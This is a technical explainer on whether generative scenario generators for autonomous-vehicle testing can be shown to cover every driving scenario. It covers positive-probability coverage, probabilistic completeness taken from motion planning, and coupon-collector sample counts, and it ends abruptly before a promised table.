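# Coverage and completeness guarantees for scenario generation in autonomous vehicle testing

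## What is a driving scenario, and what would it mean to cover them all?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving, from steering and braking to watching the road and deciding what to do next. The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation everywhere), and the term ADS applies from Level 3 upwards. Systems below Level 3 assist a human driver. Nearly every ADS works only within a limited operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its developers designed it for. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, these limits may concern place, time of day or the presence of certain kinds of traffic. A robotaxi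 that drives in one city and never in snow has a narrow ODD, but it can still meet an unlimited number of situations there.

Developers therefore test an ADS on scenarios, short stretches of driving that they can run in a simulator. They increasingly get these scenarios from a generator, a model trained on recorded driving that produces new scenarios on demand. Whether enough generated scenarios would cover everything the vehicle could meet depends first on what counts as a scenario and what counts as "everything".

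### From a sentence to a single test

The safety standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) defines a scene as a snapshot of the surroundings and everyone in them, and a scenario as a sequence of scenes over time. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) explains that a scenario becomes a test case once someone adds criteria for passing and failing.

Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, proposed three levels of description that most of the field now uses. A cut-in on a motorway illustrates them. The *functional* scenario describes the event in words: the automated vehicle drives in the left lane, and a slower car moves from the right lane into the space ahead of it. The *logical* scenario replaces the words with parameters and ranges. Two parameters are enough here: the gap between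 the vehicles when the other car enters the lane, from 0 to 100 metres, and the closing speed (the automated vehicle's speed minus the other car's), from 0 to 20 metres per second. The *concrete* scenario fixes a value for each, such as 30 metres and 5 metres per second, which gives a time to collision of six seconds if neither vehicle changes speed.

Only concrete scenarios can run as tests, and Menzel and colleagues point out that a single logical scenario with continuous ranges contains infinitely many of them. Describing a real cut-in also takes far more than two parameters, though the two chosen here account for much of the danger. UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, as reproduced by Lexploria, likewise states its cut-in rule in terms of distance and relative speed.

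This scheme is ambiguous because "thirty metres, five metres per second" describes how the cut-in begins but not how it continues. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen et al., 2025) therefore distinguishes a concrete scenario before execution, which sets the starting scene and leaves the participants' behaviour to models, from one after execution, which assigns a scene to every moment. The same starting scene can lead to a harmless merge or a crash, depending on how the ADS and the other driver behave.

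### Why developers generate scenarios

Manufacturers of driver-assistance systems used to rely on long test drives. An ADS has no attentive human as a backup, and the distance needed to prove its safety by driving alone is impractically long. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, date the turn to scenario-based testing to 2017. At first, engineers wrote scenarios from expert knowledge or extracted them from recordings. Experts can write only the scenarios they think of, and recordings consist overwhelmingly of uneventful driving. Zhou and colleagues borrow the phrase "curse of rarity" to describe how the events that matter most for safety appear least often in the data. Given enough computing time, a generator can produce any number of variations on the recorded material.

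Research on such generators has grown quickly. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) analysed 91 studies and found that researchers used language models, vision-language models and diffusion models, mostly to create, transform or reconstruct scenarios. It also identified 27 limitations, including poor generalisation to situations that are underrepresented in the training data. This is a problem because the shortage of such situations was a main reason for generating scenarios. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 31 primary studies and ten earlier surveys, and found no standard metrics for judging generated scenarios and too few scenarios specific to particular ODDs. Both surveys cover published research, so they are better evidence of what researchers are trying than of what companies rely on when they release a vehicle.

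### How a generator works

Training starts from a collection of recorded scenarios x₁, x₂, …, xₘ. The generator is a probability distribution q with adjustable parameters θ, and training looks for the θ under which the recordings are most probable, which means the largest value of

log q(x₁; θ) + log q(x₂; θ) + … + log q(xₘ; θ).

*A Gentle Introduction and Tutorial on Deep Generative Models in Transportation Research* (Choi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) derives this rule from the more basic aim of making the model's distribution differ as little as possible from the one that produced the data. Nobody can compute that difference directly, so the recordings are used in place of the distribution that produced them. Some kinds of model maximise the sum only approximately or indirectly. If each recording were just a gap and a closing speed, the learned distribution could be drawn as a smooth surface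 above a plane with those two axes, high where cut-ins are common. A kind of cut-in that appears once in 100,000 recordings contributes one term in 100,000 to the sum, so modelling it accurately does little to increase the total. To generate a scenario, a program draws random numbers and the trained model converts them into one.

*Diffusion models* do this by removing noise. Phoolari, Kara and colleagues (2026), in *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation*, trained one on 200,000 nine-second scenarios that Waymo had recorded in several American cities. They compressed the accelerations and turns of each road user into a short list of numbers, then mixed in random noise over 100 steps. At step s the mixture is √ᾱₛ times the original plus √(1 − ᾱₛ) times the noise, where ᾱₛ starts near one and shrinks, so noise comes to dominate. A neural network learned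 to estimate the noise in any such mixture. To generate a scenario, the program starts from noise, subtracts what the network estimates, and repeats until a plausible joint plan for all vehicles remains. Different starting noise gives a different scenario. Lee, Pant and Fischmeister (2026), in *Top-down Traffic Scenario Generation via Joint Initial-Goal Diffusion and Trajectory Infilling*, use diffusion only for where each road user starts and ends, and a separate model fills in the path between. Developers can also steer the denoising towards near-collisions, as Phoolari and colleagues do. Steered samples follow a different distribution from unsteered ones, so the share of them that end in a crash does not estimate the share on the road.

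*Autoregressive models* build a scenario one time step after another, each conditioned on the steps before, much as a language model adds word to word. The probability of the whole is a product:

q(x) = q(step 1) × q(step 2 | step 1) × … × q(step T | steps 1 to T − 1).

Some traffic models of this type, such as Trajeglish, which Lee and colleagues discuss, draw each step from a fixed vocabulary of small movements. UMGen, an example from Zhou and colleagues' survey, is a single model that generates the automated vehicle's motion, the map and the other road users. In the cut-in, such a model would set, several times a second, how far the other car drifts towards the lane marking. A late, abrupt cut-in requires a run of unusual movements, and their small probabilities multiply, so the model would rarely generate one.

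In driving research, *world models* now commonly means models that generate what the vehicle's sensors would record. OmniDreams, which NVIDIA presented in 2026, produces camera images a few frames at a time from a text prompt, the current state of the simulated traffic and the preceding frames. NVIDIA adapted it from a general video model using 21,000 hours of driving. It is a diffusion model that generates autoregressively, so the three labels overlap. Waymo has its own system, the Waymo World Model. World models let a test exercise more of the ADS than the trajectory generators above. A trajectory generator supplies positions and speeds, so the test can't include a camera overlooking a grey car in spray, whereas a test with generated images can.

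### Open and closed loop

In open-loop simulation, the other road users follow a preset course whatever the ADS does. Suppose the ADS brakes hard for the cut-in. A real driver behind it would brake too, but the simulated one keeps going and hits the vehicle, so the test records a collision that a real driver might well have avoided. The test can also miss a conflict that the ADS's behaviour would have provoked if the other road users could react to it.

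In closed-loop simulation, the other road users react. In Phoolari and colleagues' procedure, the generator samples a joint plan for all the other vehicles, the simulator carries out only the first part of it while the ADS follows its own policy, and the generator then samples a new plan from the resulting situation. In NVIDIA's OmniDreams, each action of the ADS also changes the next camera frames. To check the result, NVIDIA ran four driving policies through 501 scenes in both OmniDreams and an older simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. The overall incident rates ranked the policies in the same order in both, though agreement between two simulators is weaker evidence than agreement with real-world driving.

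In closed-loop testing, the probability of a completed scenario depends on the ADS as well as on the generator. For example, a cautious vehicle leads to cut-ins that an assertive one does not.

### Notation

For any set A of scenarios, let p(A) be the probability that a scenario on the road, within the ODD, belongs to A, and let q(A) be the same probability for a scenario from the generator. (Lee and colleagues swap the two letters, as is customary in diffusion research.) Let n be the number of independent samples, and let F be the set of scenarios in which the vehicle fails by the test's criteria. F depends on the version of the ADS, so a software update can change it.

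A safety assessment needs p(F). Testing on n generated scenarios produces n × q(F) failures on average, so the observed failure rate estimates p(F) only to the extent that the generator matches real traffic on F. Training moves q towards the distribution of the recorded data, and data from a few American cities may differ from the traffic where the vehicle will operate.

### Three things a test set can cover

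Coverage is the share of driving scenarios that a test set reaches. Writers measure this share in at least three ways: as a fraction of a list of scenario categories, of the volume of a parameter space, or of the total probability of the scenarios that occur in real driving.

A cut-in example with invented numbers shows how far these can diverge. A developer lists three categories: cut-in, cut-out (the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower one) and braking by the car ahead. For the cut-in, the developer divides the ranges of gap and closing speed into a grid of 200 cells, each 10 metres by 1 metre per second, and counts a cell as covered once it contains a test. On the road, 95 per cent of cut-ins have a gap above 20 metres and a closing speed below 5 metres per second, and they are spread evenly over the 40 cells in that part of the grid. The vehicle fails whenever the time to collision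 is under two seconds.

| Test set | Categories | Volume of the cut-in space | Probability of real cut-ins | Cells containing failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary test of each category | 3 of 3 | 0.5% | about 2% | none |
| 40 cut-ins, one in each common cell | 1 of 3 | 20% | 95% | none |
| 160 cut-ins, one in each other cell | 1 of 3 | 80% | 5% | all |

The second set covers nearly all real cut-ins but finds no failures, because every point in the common corner has a time to collision of at least four seconds. The third set includes a test in every cell where the vehicle can fail, though it represents only one in twenty real cut-ins. It can still miss failures, because the boundary of F passes through some cells and a single test there may land on the safe side.

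Each of the three measures has a weakness. The score on a list depends on how finely someone divides the categories, and a mild cut-in counts the same as a violent one. Volume depends on the choice of parameters. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a developer might reasonably use the square of the closing speed as the parameter. The common corner then shrinks from 20 per cent of the volume to 5 per cent, although nothing on the road has changed. Parameter ranges can also include combinations that never occur. The definition of a logical scenario allows conditions that would exclude them, such as requiring one car to be slower than another, but Neurohr and colleagues found that practitioners had not adopted such conditions. Probability avoids both problems and bears most directly on risk, but it requires knowing p, which is hardest to estimate for rare, dangerous cut-ins.

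### Coverage and completeness

A test set that combined the 40 common cells with the 160 others would cover the whole rectangle but still contain no wet road and no trailer. Completeness means that the list or space itself leaves out no relevant scenario. A coverage score cannot establish this, because it only measures how much of that list or space the tests cover.

ISO gives the example of an automatic emergency braking system on a highway that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The variables used to describe a cut-in, such as the gap and closing speed between two cars, don't describe this event, and a generator trained on vehicle positions has no variable for the appearance of a sign. More samples from that generator would cover more of the scenarios its existing variables can describe, but someone must find out that signs matter before adding a variable for them.

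ISO 21448 deals with hazards of this sort, in which every component works as built but the vehicle still behaves dangerously because its specification or abilities fall short. ISO calls the absence of unreasonable risk from such shortcomings the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. The standard sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developer knows of them and whether they are hazardous. A cut-in at 10 metres and 10 metres per second that the vehicle has failed in simulation is known and hazardous, and engineers can modify the system to deal with it. The misread sign was unknown and hazardous before anyone had thought of it.

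*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) summarises the method as shrinking the unknown hazardous area until the remaining risk is acceptable. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) cites the standard's caution that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, whereas risk also depends on how often they occur and how severe the harm is. In the notation above, if K is the set of known scenarios, the quantity of interest is the probability p of the part of F outside K, weighted by severity. Removing most scenarios from the unknown hazardous area may barely lower the risk if the frequent ones remain.

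ISO requires a test strategy to consider "sufficient coverage of the relevant scenario space". *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, found that the standard offers 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk, but no method or metric for determining how many hazardous scenarios exist or how probable they are. The review also interprets the standard as requiring generated scenarios to model the whole ODD, including foreseeable misuse. On that reading, the generator must be complete before any sampling begins, because sampling can make an unknown scenario known only if the generator can produce it.

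## What does it prove that a generator gives every scenario a positive probability?

One way to argue that a generator is complete is to show that it has *positive-probability coverage*, meaning that it gives every scenario region of interest a probability above zero. This implies that the generator will reach any such region given enough samples. The proof is short and correct, but it doesn't give the number of samples needed, and several common features of real generators make its premise false.

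### The argument

Suppose a generator describes each scenario by a list of numbers, and its probability density (probability per unit of volume) is above zero at every possible list. Choose a region A that has some volume, such as all cut-ins with a gap between 10 and 11 metres and a closing speed between 9 and 10 metres per second. Adding up a positive density over a region with volume gives a positive total, so q(A) is above zero. Call it q for short. One sample misses A with probability 1 − q, and n independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Hence

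probability of at least one hit = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Since 1 − q is less than one, (1 − q)^n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the probability of a hit tends to 1. This holds whatever A contains, so A could be the failure set F, as long as F has some volume.

The argument has to be about regions, because a continuous distribution gives every single point a probability of zero. A cut-in at precisely 30 metres and 5 metres per second will almost surely never appear, however long the generator runs. This is harmless for most testing, since a vehicle that fails at a gap of 10 metres will normally fail at 10.01 metres too. It matters if a failure needs an exact coincidence, such as a software fault that occurs only when two vehicles have identical speeds. In a plot of one speed against the other, F is then a line with no area, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

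### From robot paths to road traffic

The idea comes from motion planning, the part of robotics that deals with finding a path among obstacles. Mapping every position a robot arm can take usually requires too much computation, so many planners draw positions or movements at random and join the ones that avoid collisions. In *Notions of completeness*, part of a planning textbook, LaValle (2020) distinguishes three guarantees. A *complete* algorithm always reports correctly, in finite time, whether a path exists. A *resolution complete* algorithm checks an ever denser set of points, chosen without randomness. It finds a path in finite time if there is one but may run forever if there is none. For a *probabilistically complete* algorithm, the probability of finding an existing path tends to one as the number of samples grows. LaValle adds that the rate of convergence is the most relevant information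 and is usually very hard to establish.

A floor on the sampling density gives some information about the rate. *Extended LASMP* (2026), which presents a planner for drones, assumes that the density never falls below a positive constant λ, so a region of volume V has a probability of at least λ × V. The proof covers the path with a chain of small regions, and each iteration has at least a fixed chance of extending the search from one region to the next. A Gaussian distribution, from which diffusion models draw their starting noise, has no such floor over an unlimited space, because its density approaches zero far from the centre.

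In *Potential Based Diffusion Motion Planning*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2024) claimed probabilistic completeness for a diffusion model that plans movements for robot arms and for a point in a maze. The model doesn't generate driving tests, but the same reasoning would apply. They take a trajectory that satisfies the constraints and note that all trajectories within some small distance τ of it do too. The integral of the model's density over that neighbourhood is positive, so they conclude that the probability of at least one of n sampled trajectories being valid tends to one as n grows. The proof assumes that the density is above zero everywhere, that there is a margin around the valid trajectory and, implicitly, that the samples are independent. Luo and colleagues assert the first assumption as a property of learned distributions without deriving it, and they don't estimate the integral.

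In practice, samples can easily fail to be independent. When a plan collided with something, Luo and colleagues' program added some noise to it, denoised it again and replaced the colliding parts. For two robot arms working side by side, three such attempts raised the success rate from 45.5 to 69.8 per cent, five from 47.3 to 77.3, and ten from 47.0 to 80.8. Going from five attempts to ten therefore added little. Luo and colleagues suggest that the remaining plans had gone so badly wrong that the model would have to start again from pure noise. The formula for independent samples doesn't apply to these retries, because each began from the failed plan. A developer who generates a thousand variations on one recorded cut-in has a similar problem, because they all start from the same recording.

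Hassidof, Jurgenson and Solovey (2025), in *Train-Once Plan-Anywhere Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Diffusion Trees*, derive the premise that Luo and colleagues assert. Their planner, DiTree, uses a generative model to propose actions and a search tree to combine them. They consider two kinds of sampler. One adds fresh Gaussian noise at every step, including the last, so its output is a Gaussian around a computed value and has positive density everywhere. The other draws only its starting point at random, then moves that point in directions given by a neural network. If those directions change at a limited rate from place to place (a Lipschitz condition), each output comes from exactly one starting point and varies continuously with it. Any small region of outputs therefore comes from a region of starting noise that has positive probability.

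From this Hassidof and colleagues prove that the planner fails after k samples with a probability of at most a × e^(−bk), for some positive constants a and b. They give no values for the constants, and b can be so small that the bound falls very slowly. The value of b depends partly on the probability that several actions in a row all fall close to the right ones. If there were ten such actions and each had a one per cent chance of doing so, the probability for the whole sequence would be 10⁻²⁰.

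### A version for driving

*Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2021) brought these notions of completeness to driving tests. It treats a scenario as a state (the positions and speeds of all vehicles, and possibly the road surface and weather) that changes over time. A vehicle is safe within a set of states if it never leaves the set after starting in it. The set represents the ODD, and the task is to check whether the ODD a developer has claimed is safe in this sense.

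In the simplest version, a program draws N starting states independently from the set, runs each one in a simulator, and accepts the set if no run leaves it. Suppose that in truth more than a fraction ε of the states lead out. The probability that all N draws miss them is then at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is the earlier formula with ε in place of q. To push this probability below β, the program needs

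N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

Weng and colleagues calculate that 4,603 runs are needed for ε = 0.001 and 99 per cent confidence. They obtain a number, whereas Luo and colleagues obtain only a limit, because Weng and colleagues choose ε beforehand and so accept that up to one starting state in a thousand may still lead out of the safe set.

The result requires that the starting states are independent, that the simulator can start from any state, and that disturbances such as changes in tyre friction stay within bounds. The figure of 4,603 also depends on the vehicle under test and the surrounding traffic behaving deterministically. If their behaviour is random, one visit to a state is not enough, because a second run from the same state may end differently. The fraction ε is defined relative to the distribution that supplies the starting states, so if that is a generator, the result applies to the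 road only as far as q matches p.

Weng and colleagues also studied the harder task of finding a safe set when nobody has proposed one, where more samples do not always help. One scheme starts with all states and, whenever a run goes wrong, deletes its starting state and every state within a distance δ. Some of the deleted neighbours may belong to the safe set, and further sampling never restores them. They also classify a second scheme as incomplete. It guesses whole sets at random and tests each guess, and their reason is that the chance c of a correct guess stays constant. But by the formula above, repeated guessing eventually succeeds for any c above zero, so their conclusion holds only when c is zero.

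Researchers have also used planning methods to generate tests directly. *A Scenario-Based Development Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes using rapidly-exploring random trees, a family of probabilistically complete planners, to create test scenes with more than 2,300 elements. Developers of learned traffic generators, such as the token-based models Trajeglish and TrajTok discussed below, tend instead to base their case for coverage on design choices and benchmark scores.

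### What is missing is a lower bound

To find how many samples give a 95 per cent chance of at least one hit, set (1 − q)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for n. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so

n ≈ 3/q.

A region with q = 10⁻⁶ needs about 3 million samples. If each simulated test takes ten seconds, a thousand machines can run them all in a little over eight hours. Now suppose that the region lies more than ten standard deviations above the mean of a Gaussian. Its probability is about 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴, and n is about 4 × 10²³. A generator that produced a million scenarios a second would need some 12 billion years. (Learned generators may have heavier or lighter tails than a Gaussian, a matter for a later section, and reaching many regions at once takes more samples than reaching one.)

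Positive-probability coverage holds in both cases because the proof requires only that q is above zero. The proof therefore doesn't show whether a developer will reach a region overnight or nobody will ever reach it.

A generator that picks every number uniformly at random, with no training at all, has the same guarantee. It does well on the two-parameter cut-in from the previous section, where the vehicle fails in a fifth of the rectangle, so 15 uniform samples are enough for a 95 per cent chance of finding a failure. A generator that imitated real traffic would put at most 5 per cent of its samples in that fifth and would need at least about 60. Uniform sampling does much worse on whole trajectories. If an ordinary cut-in takes 50 successive steering and speed choices, and each must fall within a particular tenth of its range, uniform sampling produces one with probability 10⁻⁵⁰, and most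 of its output would be cars that steer and change speed erratically.

Hassidof and colleagues' experiments include examples of both kinds. On two of their mazes, a simulated car steered by the generative model alone, without the search tree, failed in all 20 trials of up to two minutes each. A classical planner that drew its actions uniformly succeeded in 95 per cent of trials on one of these mazes and in half on the other. With a four-legged robot, which has many more joints to coordinate, the uniform planner never succeeded in a corridor, while the model alone succeeded in 60 per cent of trials. The classical planner also used a search tree, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sampling. But it does show that a guarantee common to both methods is little help in predicting which will find a path in the time available.

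### Which generators have the property?

The assumption that the generator's density q is positive everywhere often fails in working software. Sometimes q becomes exactly zero in certain regions, so drawing more samples will never reach them, or it only becomes very small.

Token-based generators show the difference most clearly. At each time step, such a model scores every movement in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities using exponentials, which are always positive, so every movement starts with a positive probability. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) uses a toy example of four options, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, to illustrate the settings that developers then apply. The last option has a probability of about 1.9 per cent. Lowering the *temperature*, a number that divides all the scores, from 1 to 0.5 cuts this to about 0.08 per cent, but the probability stays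 positive at any temperature above zero. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the k most probable options, so with k = 3 the last option has a probability of exactly zero. *Nucleus* sampling (also called top-p) keeps the most probable options until their combined probability reaches a threshold. A threshold of 95 per cent also removes the last option.

*Trajeglish* (2023) reports some results for a traffic model with a nucleus threshold of 0.995, which removes at most half a per cent of the probability at each step. Over 80 successive choices, up to a third of what the full model would generate could contain at least one forbidden movement, and a late, violent swerve is likely to contain several. Other results used a threshold of 1.0, which removes nothing, and a temperature of 1.5. Higher temperatures improved the scores, and *Trajeglish* attributes this to the benchmark penalising missing behaviour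 much more than wrong frequencies. This model can therefore run with every token available, and a developer can check the settings to see whether it does.

Even then, the generator has no density in the sense the proof requires, because its vocabulary is finite, like those in *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (2024) and *Learning Rollout from Sampling* (2026). With a finite vocabulary and a finite number of steps, only finitely many trajectories can follow from a given starting scene. There are so many that a region of moderate size will usually contain some and have a positive q. But q is zero for a small region that lies between trajectories, and for any region beyond the most extreme token. For example, if the hardest braking in the vocabulary is 8 metres per second squared, no sequence brakes at 9. *TrajTok* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reduced this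 problem by building the vocabulary partly from rules. It smoothed and expanded the area that recorded movements occupied, then placed one token in each part of it, so the vocabulary includes movements that never occurred in the recordings. Movements outside the expanded area still have no token.

Clipping has the same effect in models with continuous outputs. A program that limits acceleration to a fixed range moves every more extreme value to the edge of the range, so q is zero beyond it. Filters that discard implausible scenarios also make q zero in the regions they reject. Developers have good reason to use them. Zhou and colleagues warn that without physical constraints or filtering, diffusion models risk producing scenarios that look plausible but break the laws of motion. A filter that removes only impossible movements loses no coverage, because p is zero there too. But limits based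 on what is usual can exclude events that do happen. For example, a rule that rejects any car crossing the central reservation would exclude a real kind of accident.

Guidance, which steers a diffusion model towards samples with a desired property, normally leaves q tiny instead of zero. Luo and colleagues set their guidance scale to 2, which sharpens the distribution around trajectories that fit the stated conditions. Roughly, a trajectory that the conditions make a thousand times less likely becomes a million times less likely. Guidance towards danger works the same way. DiffScene, by Zhou and colleagues, steers its samples with several adversarial objectives. This makes the dangers those objectives describe more frequent, but can make other dangers rarer than they would be without steering.

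Conditioning on fixed inputs is more restrictive. Song and colleagues found that diffusion-based generators often take the map, the road layout and the earlier movements of vehicles as given. If a generator gets all its maps from a library, q is zero for any junction outside the library, even if the model could handle it. DiffRoad, which the same survey covers, generates the roads too, so it avoids this limit.

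*Mode collapse* means that a generator reproduces only some of the varieties in its training data. Whether the others have vanished or become very rare depends on how the model works. If it adds Gaussian noise to its final output, the missing varieties still have a positive probability. If the output is a fixed function of the starting noise, their probability can be zero. Hassidof and colleagues' proof rules this out only for a computation in infinitely small steps, but their own planner takes a single step for speed. In the standard form of flow matching, the method they use, an ideally trained network's first direction leads from every starting point to the average of the training data for the given conditions. One full-length step would therefore put all samples on that average. The real proposals differ because of imperfect training and varied conditions, not because of the theorem.

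Compression can also leave scenarios outside a generator's support. Phoolari and colleagues' traffic generator, described in the previous section, uses a decoder to expand a short list of numbers into the movements of each road user. If a decoder turns ten numbers into eighty, its outputs form a ten-dimensional surface in an eighty-dimensional space. This surface has no volume, and q is zero for every region it doesn't pass through.

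Computers also limit which values a generator can produce. The Box–Muller transform, a common way to generate Gaussian random numbers, never gives a value more than about 6.7 standard deviations from the mean with 32-bit random inputs, or about 9.4 with 64-bit inputs. It would therefore never reach the region ten standard deviations out, which exact Gaussian sampling would take 12 billion years to reach.

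The hardest case is an event that the scene format cannot express, such as the misread road sign in ISO's example. Its q is zero even if the density is positive over the entire space, because the event lies outside that space. A higher temperature or added noise will not change this, since both only alter variables that the format already includes.

If a scenario never appears in a generator's outputs, the outputs alone don't show whether its probability q is zero or just tiny. We would expect a million samples to miss the scenario whether q is zero or 10⁻⁹. To tell the two cases apart, an engineer has to inspect the generator's vocabulary, sampling settings, filters and format.

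### Is it at least a necessary condition?

Defenders of the guarantee can accept all this and still argue that full support is necessary, though not sufficient. Without it, some regions will never be reached however many samples are drawn, and proving it rules out such blind spots. This is a good reason to check for zeros. A developer who discovers that nucleus sampling is switched on, or that a filter deletes all overlapping vehicles, has found a gap that a larger sample would not have revealed. Methods that estimate failure rates by reweighting samples also need q to be above zero wherever real failures occur.

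The reply is too strong. Full support rules out blind spots only among scenarios that the chosen format can express, and the misread sign is not one of them. A test programme also doesn't strictly need a generator with full support, since engineers can write the missing scenarios by hand or use a second generator with different gaps.

The property is also easy to obtain. Hassidof and colleagues point out that adding a small amount of Gaussian noise to each output gives full support to a generator that lacks it. For example, if a model never produces gaps below 5 metres, adding noise with a standard deviation of one centimetre gives a gap below 4 metres a positive probability. But such a gap requires noise of at least 100 standard deviations, which has a probability below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰. The theorem then applies to the generator, although the tests are no better than before.

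A more useful repair is to supply the missing lower bound by mixing in uniform samples. In *Learning Sampling Distributions for Robot Motion Planning*, Ichter, Harrison and Pavone (2017) trained a model to propose promising positions for a robot and mixed its samples with uniform ones. The model's density, as they define it, includes a little Gaussian noise, so it is positive everywhere. But they warn that if the learned sampler misses a region, it will keep missing it even with more samples. In trials with a simulated spacecraft, mixtures with 75 per cent or more learned samples kept failing on a few problems as the sample count rose. They settled on an equal mix, and their completeness guarantee relies only on the uniform samples.

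For a scenario generator, the same mixture would give every region a q of at least half its share of the total volume. A region that fills a thousandth of the space would have a q of at least 0.0005, so about 6,000 samples would give at least a 95 per cent chance of reaching it. This quantitative guarantee weakens quickly as scenarios gain parameters. With ten parameters, a region that spans a tenth of each range fills only 10⁻¹⁰ of the space, and guaranteeing the same chance would take about 60 billion samples.

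## How many samples are needed, and how much stays unseen?

A generator reaches a single region of probability q within about 3/q samples, with 95 per cent confidence. When there are many regions, the coupon collector problem gives the number of samples needed to reach all of them, but this number depends on the probability of the rarest region, which developers seldom know. The Good–Turing estimate gives the total probability of the regions still unseen when sampling stops. It can be calculated without knowing the rarest region's probability, but it is least reliable when only a few very rare regions remain unseen.

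### Collecting every category

Generating scenarios to cover a list of categories is like buying packets to complete a set of picture cards. Nearly every early packet holds a new card, but the last few cards take a long time to turn up, especially if the publisher printed fewer of them. Let K be the number of categories on the list, and qᵢ the probability that a generated scenario belongs to category i. These probabilities may add up to less than one, because some scenarios may fit no category.

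All n independent samples miss category i with probability (1 − qᵢ)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−n qᵢ). The probability of missing at least one category cannot exceed the sum of these terms. If q_min is the smallest of the qᵢ, each term is at most e^(−n q_min), so

probability of missing at least one category ≤ K × e^(−n q_min).

To push this down to δ, a developer needs

n ≥ ln(K/δ) / q_min.

For 1,000 categories and δ = 0.05, ln(K/δ) is about 9.9. The generator needs about 9.9 million samples if q_min is 10⁻⁶, and about 990 million if it is 10⁻⁸. At ten seconds a test, a thousand machines would run 9.9 million tests in a little over a day and 990 million in nearly four months. The number of categories matters much less than the probability of the rarest one. A million categories with a probability of 10⁻⁶ each would take 16.8 million samples, only 70 per cent more than a thousand categories with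 the same q_min.

The bound holds even in the worst case. *Optimization results for a generalized coupon collector problem* (Anceaume, Busnel and colleagues, 2015) proved that, for a given smallest probability, seeing every category takes longest when all but one have that probability. In the example, 999 categories would have a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the chance of missing at least one after 9.9 million samples would be 4.9 per cent, so the bound is nearly exact. If only one category were that rare and the others were common, about 3 million samples would be enough. Seeing every category is fastest when all are equally common, and a thousand such categories take fewer than 10,000 samples. An exact formula exists for any mixture of probabilities, but it has a term for every subset of the categories. A thousand categories have about 10³⁰¹ subsets, so researchers use bounds or simulation instead.

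Finding q_min is the hard part, because a sample can't show how rare a category is if that category never appeared in it. Ichter and colleagues' equal mix of learned and uniform samples is one of the few ways to obtain a lower bound on q_min. If the list consists of 1,000 cells of equal volume, about 20,000 samples from such a mix will reach them all with 95 per cent confidence. The method gives no lower bound for categories such as "a lorry sheds its load", because their volume is unknown.

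### When can a developer stop collecting data?

In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) applied the coupon collector's problem to automated driving to decide when a catalogue of scenario types is complete. Their samples are recordings of real driving, so the probabilities in their calculation come from the road distribution, p.

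A developer first sorts the recorded scenarios into types and estimates how often each occurs. All of these types have already appeared, so Hauer and colleagues add a hypothetical undiscovered type with probability p_new before applying the coupon calculation. They scale down the other probabilities so that the total remains 1, then simulate the collection many times to find the number of samples S by which, for instance, 95 per cent of the simulated collections are complete. If the developer has recorded more than S scenarios, the catalogue counts as complete for types with a probability of at least p_new.

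Hauer and colleagues tried the method on four catalogues. Three were invented, and the fourth used frequencies of six scenario types from data collected by the US Department of Transportation. In one invented case, the developer has 50,000 motorway scenarios of 45 types. With p_new = 10⁻⁴ and 99 per cent confidence, S is 46,561, so the developer can stop. If p_new is 10⁻⁵ instead, S rises to 512,982 and they have to keep collecting. The developer can't tell from the data which value of p_new is right, and Hauer and colleagues acknowledge that choosing one in advance is difficult.

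They conclude from the 50,000 scenarios that, with 99 per cent probability, no unknown type with a probability of 10⁻⁴ or more exists. The calculation supports a weaker statement, that a single such type would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of being missing from the whole sample. If there were a hundred such types, the chance that at least one was missing would be about one in two.

The coupon bound can allow for any number of unknown types. Probabilities add up to one, so at most 1/p types can have a probability of p or more, and 1/p can replace K in the bound. In *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, Painsky (2022) proved an upper confidence limit on the probability of the most likely category missing from a sample, without assuming a known number of categories. For 50,000 samples and 99 per cent confidence, his limit is about 2.6 × 10⁻⁴. The motorway data would therefore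 rule out unknown types with probabilities above that level, but types with probabilities between 10⁻⁴ and 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ could still be missing.

Hauer and colleagues also point out that more data from the flatlands is unlikely to reveal scenarios typical of the mountains. Their calculation assumes that the recordings are independent draws from all the traffic the vehicle will meet, and recordings made only in the flatlands violate that assumption.

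### Categories found by a neural network

In the original method, someone has to decide what the types are. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network for most of this. The researchers took highD, a public collection of drone recordings of German motorways, and cut it into three-second scenarios with up to nine vehicles. The network compresses each scenario into 64 numbers and assigns it to the nearest entry in a learned catalogue. The researchers chose the catalogue's size and trained three versions on the same 9,841 scenarios. The trained versions used 64, 128 and 253 categories.

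They then ran the coupon calculation on each version. The table shows how many samples each version, and each of three of Hauer and colleagues' invented catalogues, needs for 95 per cent confidence.

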